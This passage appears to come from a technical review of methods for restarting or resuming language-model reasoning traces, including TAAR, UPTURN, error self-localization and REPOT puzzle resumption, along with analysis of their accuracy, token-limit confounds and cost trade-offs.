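| 120B | 80.6% | 79.2% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues call the comparison matched because both methods get four attempts, but TAAR used about 31% more tokens overall. More plain attempts would not raise the average accuracy per attempt, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain. The paper does not include a more useful control, which would restart the same suspicious traces from the problem statement.

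It does include cuts at fixed positions, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace. On four of the benchmarks, the 4B model scored 52.7% to 54.1% with these cuts, compared with 56.4% with TAAR. Plain sampling scored 54.0%, calculated from the published scores, so fixed cuts did not help this model and predicted cuts helped slightly. For the 20B model, the best fixed cut scored within a point of TAAR. That difference is too small to interpret because three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

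Restarting too often can lower accuracy. When the controller restarted the 20B model at every trap it detected, regardless of the predicted chance of escape, average accuracy on the four benchmarks was 69.1%, compared with 71.5% for plain sampling. Some restarts must have replaced right answers with wrong ones. A strong model has more right answers that a restart could replace, which may be why TAAR did not help the 120B model. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that restarts can discard useful work when a prefix is nearly correct.

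The predictor could detect traps from the first 20% of a trace with a ranking score above 0.7, where chance is 0.5. But it may have been detecting hard problems rather than errors in the trace. In the paper's dataset, 53% of traces on the easiest group of problems contained a trap, compared with 100% on the hardest, so a predictor that used only difficulty would also score well.

### The same words in a new message

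Jeon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" or an instruction to a model's own reasoning made little difference, while sending the same words as a new user message helped a lot. A poor choice of where to cut the reasoning does not explain the difference, because even when they trained a separate system to find the best places to add words, the gains were smaller than with a new message for every model.

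To send a new message, the software closes the model's unfinished reply, adds the user's text and opens a new reply. The old reasoning stays in the context, but the model now has a request to answer instead of a sentence to continue. Even an empty message raised accuracy in all three models tested. The most effective wording was "Resolve this concisely."

UPTURN, the method they built on this result, uses two small trained networks. One estimates the probability that a trace's final answer is right. If the estimate is below 40%, or the trace has no answer, the other network picks a paragraph break. UPTURN cuts the trace there, sends "Resolve this concisely." and generates one new reply within the original token limit. The network that picks the cut was trained only with a reward for new replies that reached the correct final answer, so it needed no labels showing where the errors were.

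UPTURN raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3% across four models and six mathematics benchmarks. The baseline made 32 complete attempts per problem, while UPTURN made 16 and corrected each at most once. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, UPTURN generated 36% fewer tokens than the baseline and took 15% less time.

Making 32 attempts instead of 16 does not improve their average accuracy, so that measure does not account for the baseline's additional attempts. The last two rows of this table take those attempts into account.

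| | 32 plain attempts | UPTURN with 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy of an attempt | 37.1% | 55.3% |
| Problems with at least one right attempt | 53.5% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy when the first network picks one answer | 52.0% | 63.0% |

For someone who needs a single answer, the gain is therefore 11 points.

Knowing which attempts had failed barely improved UPTURN's accuracy. When Jeon and colleagues used it to redo only the attempts known to be wrong, average accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 55.2% when they used it to redo every attempt. Accuracy before correction was 37.3%, so the rise to 55.9% means that a single new reply corrected about 30% of the failed attempts.

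The point of no return measured in the earlier sections therefore applies only when the model continues without a new message. Adding a message after that point may still rescue the trace.

### How many of these failures were unfinished answers

Many of the failures that UPTURN corrected probably happened because the attempt ran out of tokens, not because the reasoning contained an error. The limit was 8,192 tokens, which is low for these models, and Jeon and colleagues do not report how many attempts reached it.

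Their figures for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 suggest that most of the failed attempts reached the token limit. The average attempt was about 7,680 tokens long, and 32.6% of attempts were right. Even if every wrong attempt had reached the limit, the right ones would have averaged about 6,600 tokens. If only half of the wrong attempts had reached it, the remaining attempts, both right and wrong, would have averaged about 7,400 tokens, which is implausibly close to the limit.

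The results for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B are even clearer. It solved 5.8% of AIME 2024 problems under this limit, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 75.0% for the same model, presumably with a much higher limit. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, it scored 20.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. That is hard to explain unless many attempts ended without an answer.

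UPTURN raised this model's AIME 2024 score to 43.8%, still far below what the model can score with more tokens. For this model, the software also opens and immediately closes the thinking passage in the new reply, which saves tokens by making the model answer without another long stretch of reasoning.

The advantage over plain sampling shrank as Jeon and colleagues raised the limit:

| Token limit | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
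| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 8,000 | +14.1 points | +16.9 | +30.3 |
| About 16,000 | +5.3 | +5.0 | +18.2 |
| About 24,000 | None | None | +7.0 |

The network that picks the cut was trained only at the lowest limit, so retraining it might improve results at higher limits. Even so, much of UPTURN's benefit seems to come from making a model finish within the limit.

The token limit may also explain part of the drop in success that Jeon and colleagues measured as the cuts moved later, since some of those prefixes may have contained sound reasoning that was just too long. The experiment still shows that a new message can succeed where plain resampling with the same remaining tokens fails, but it does not measure how often a message would rescue a model that had made a real mistake and had plenty of tokens left.

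### Cuts that the model chooses itself

A model can also look for the error in its own reasoning. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters wrote one step per paragraph. If the final answer was wrong, the same model read the numbered steps and named the first faulty one. The software cut the trace before that step, and the model continued from there. This could repeat up to ten times.

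In one set of experiments, the researchers used an answer key to decide whether to run another round of corrections. They reported a lift of 15% to 31%, depending on the model. This overstates what the method could achieve in normal use, because the key stops the process as soon as a right answer appears. The main comparison also leaves out repeated fresh attempts, which would benefit from such a key too.

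Samanta and colleagues compared numbered steps with ordinary text. For the text version, they joined the same steps into one unbroken solution and asked the model to quote the passage where the error began. Models corrected 34% more wrong solutions when they could refer to a numbered step.

Where the trace was cut seemed to matter a lot. Three Claude models independently marked the first error in each trace, and their labels were combined. Continuations succeeded 2.7 times as often when the prefix ended before this error as when it included it.

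In one example, Qwen2.5-32B was asked to find the distance between two parallel lines and used a wrong method in step 3. It first marked step 4 as the error, so the wrong method stayed in the prefix and led to another wrong answer. In the next round, it marked step 3 as the error, used a different method and got the correct distance, 7.

The 2.7 figure is consistent with the earlier evidence that leaving an error in the text lowers the chance of success. It probably overstates the effect, because both finding the error and reaching the right answer are easier on easy problems. The figure also counts any cut before the error as good, however early it is. A model that always placed the error at step 1 would never keep an error in the prefix, but it would be restarting every solution from scratch.

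Without an answer key, the model has to judge whether its answer is wrong. Under these conditions, the method corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the right ones. If w is the share of answers that are wrong to begin with, correction raises accuracy only if

0.108 × w > 0.039 × (1 − w)

This requires w to be above about 27%, so with these rates a model that is already right more than 73% of the time would be more accurate if it kept its original answers. The actual threshold depends on the model, since some judge their own work much more reliably than others.

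Repeated checking also made the judgements worse. The models flagged more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. A version that passed the model's criticisms on to the next attempt worked better for the models that judged their answers most reliably. For all models with at least 14 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed two methods that rewrite the whole answer.

### Restarting from a state that a program has checked

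In some puzzles, a program can determine where a plan first breaks the rules. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) used this to compare resuming from just before that point with starting again. A model wrote a Python program that printed a list of moves for a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi, and a simulator carried out the moves until it reached an illegal one. To resume, the model received the last legal state, the moves available from it and an error message, and planned the remaining moves. The alternative was to make a completely new plan. Both methods allowed at most one additional call to the model.

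The last two columns include only the problems on which the first plan failed in both conditions.

| Model | Resume, all 775 puzzles | Start again, all puzzles | Resume after failure | Start again after failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning | 96.9% | 96.6% | 60.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.7% | 84.1% | 17.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 87.5% | 12.6% | 13.6% |
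| GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning | 61.4% | 68.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Across all puzzles, resuming was clearly better only for Gemini and clearly worse only for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. The other two differences were within sampling noise. A prefix known to contain no illegal moves is therefore not always worth keeping. A legal move can still lead away from the goal, which the checker does not detect.

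The temperature was zero, which may have made fresh attempts less likely to succeed. With so little randomness, a model tends to repeat its first plan when it gets the same prompt, whereas resuming gives it a different prompt. This could explain part of Gemini's low success rate of 3.6% on fresh attempts.

Mazaheri also planted a wrong move about a third of the way through each of 550 correct plans. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning solved 59.6% of these puzzles when it continued from the middle of the plan and 94.5% when it restarted from the initial state. For Gemini, the two rates were almost equal (80.7% and 82.4%). With only an error message and the state after the planted move, the success rate fell to 3.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 20.7% for Gemini. Both models could benefit from detailed information about the failure without keeping the earlier moves.

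### From the prefix or from the problem

Mazaheri gives a condition for when resuming beats starting again:

q(r − b) > (1 − p − q)(b − b′)

Here p is the probability that the first plan succeeds, and q is the probability that it fails but leaves a usable prefix. Resuming from such a prefix succeeds with probability r. A fresh attempt succeeds with probability b after any failure, and with probability b′ after a failure that left no usable prefix.

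Let s be the success probability of a fresh attempt on the problems that have a usable prefix. Since b is the weighted average of s and b′, the inequality reduces to r > s. Resuming is better if the model is more likely to succeed from the prefix than from the problem statement alone. This is the comparison from the earlier sections between the prefix's success probability and the base pass rate.

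Neither probability is known in advance, so Mazaheri tried a simple rule of starting again if the legal moves make up less than 15% of the plan and resuming otherwise. Across four open-weight models, this averaged 50.0%, compared with 50.2% for always resuming and 52.3% for always starting again. The rule beat always starting again on three of the four models. But for those three, most failed plans were empty or nearly empty, and the rule led to resuming on only one to three of the 120 problems. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a longer prefix is worth keeping.

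The best place to restart can depend on how many tokens each attempt uses, as well as how often it succeeds. If a checker can recognise a right answer, for example by running tests, the model can keep trying until it succeeds. This takes about c/v tokens, where c is the average number of tokens per attempt and v is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Suppose a fresh attempt uses 8,000 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, while continuing from halfway uses 4,000 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time. Starting afresh then takes about 27,000 tokens per success, while continuing from halfway takes only 20,000 despite its lower success rate.

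This saving is probably the main reason to keep a prefix, because Bulut's comparison suggests that a prefix rarely supplies anything a fresh start could not.

The calculation assumes that every continuation from the prefix has the same 20% chance of success. In practice, the prefix may be either sound or hopeless, and each failure makes it more likely to be hopeless. Suppose half of such prefixes have a 40% chance of success and the other half have none. The first continuation has a 20% chance of success. That chance falls to 15% after one failure and about 11% after two. A fresh attempt has a 30% chance but uses twice as many tokens, which is equivalent to about 15% for the tokens used by one continuation. In this example, the model should return to the problem after two failed continuations.

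The best choice also depends on why the trace failed. If it ran out of tokens, it may contain no error, and a higher limit or a request for a concise answer may be enough. If it reached a wrong answer and a reliable check shows where the error began, sampling a few continuations from just before that point is a reasonable first step. If the location of the error is a guess, the prefix may still contain it, so a fresh start is safer. If the model is usually right and its own doubt is the only sign of failure, it may be best not to restart.
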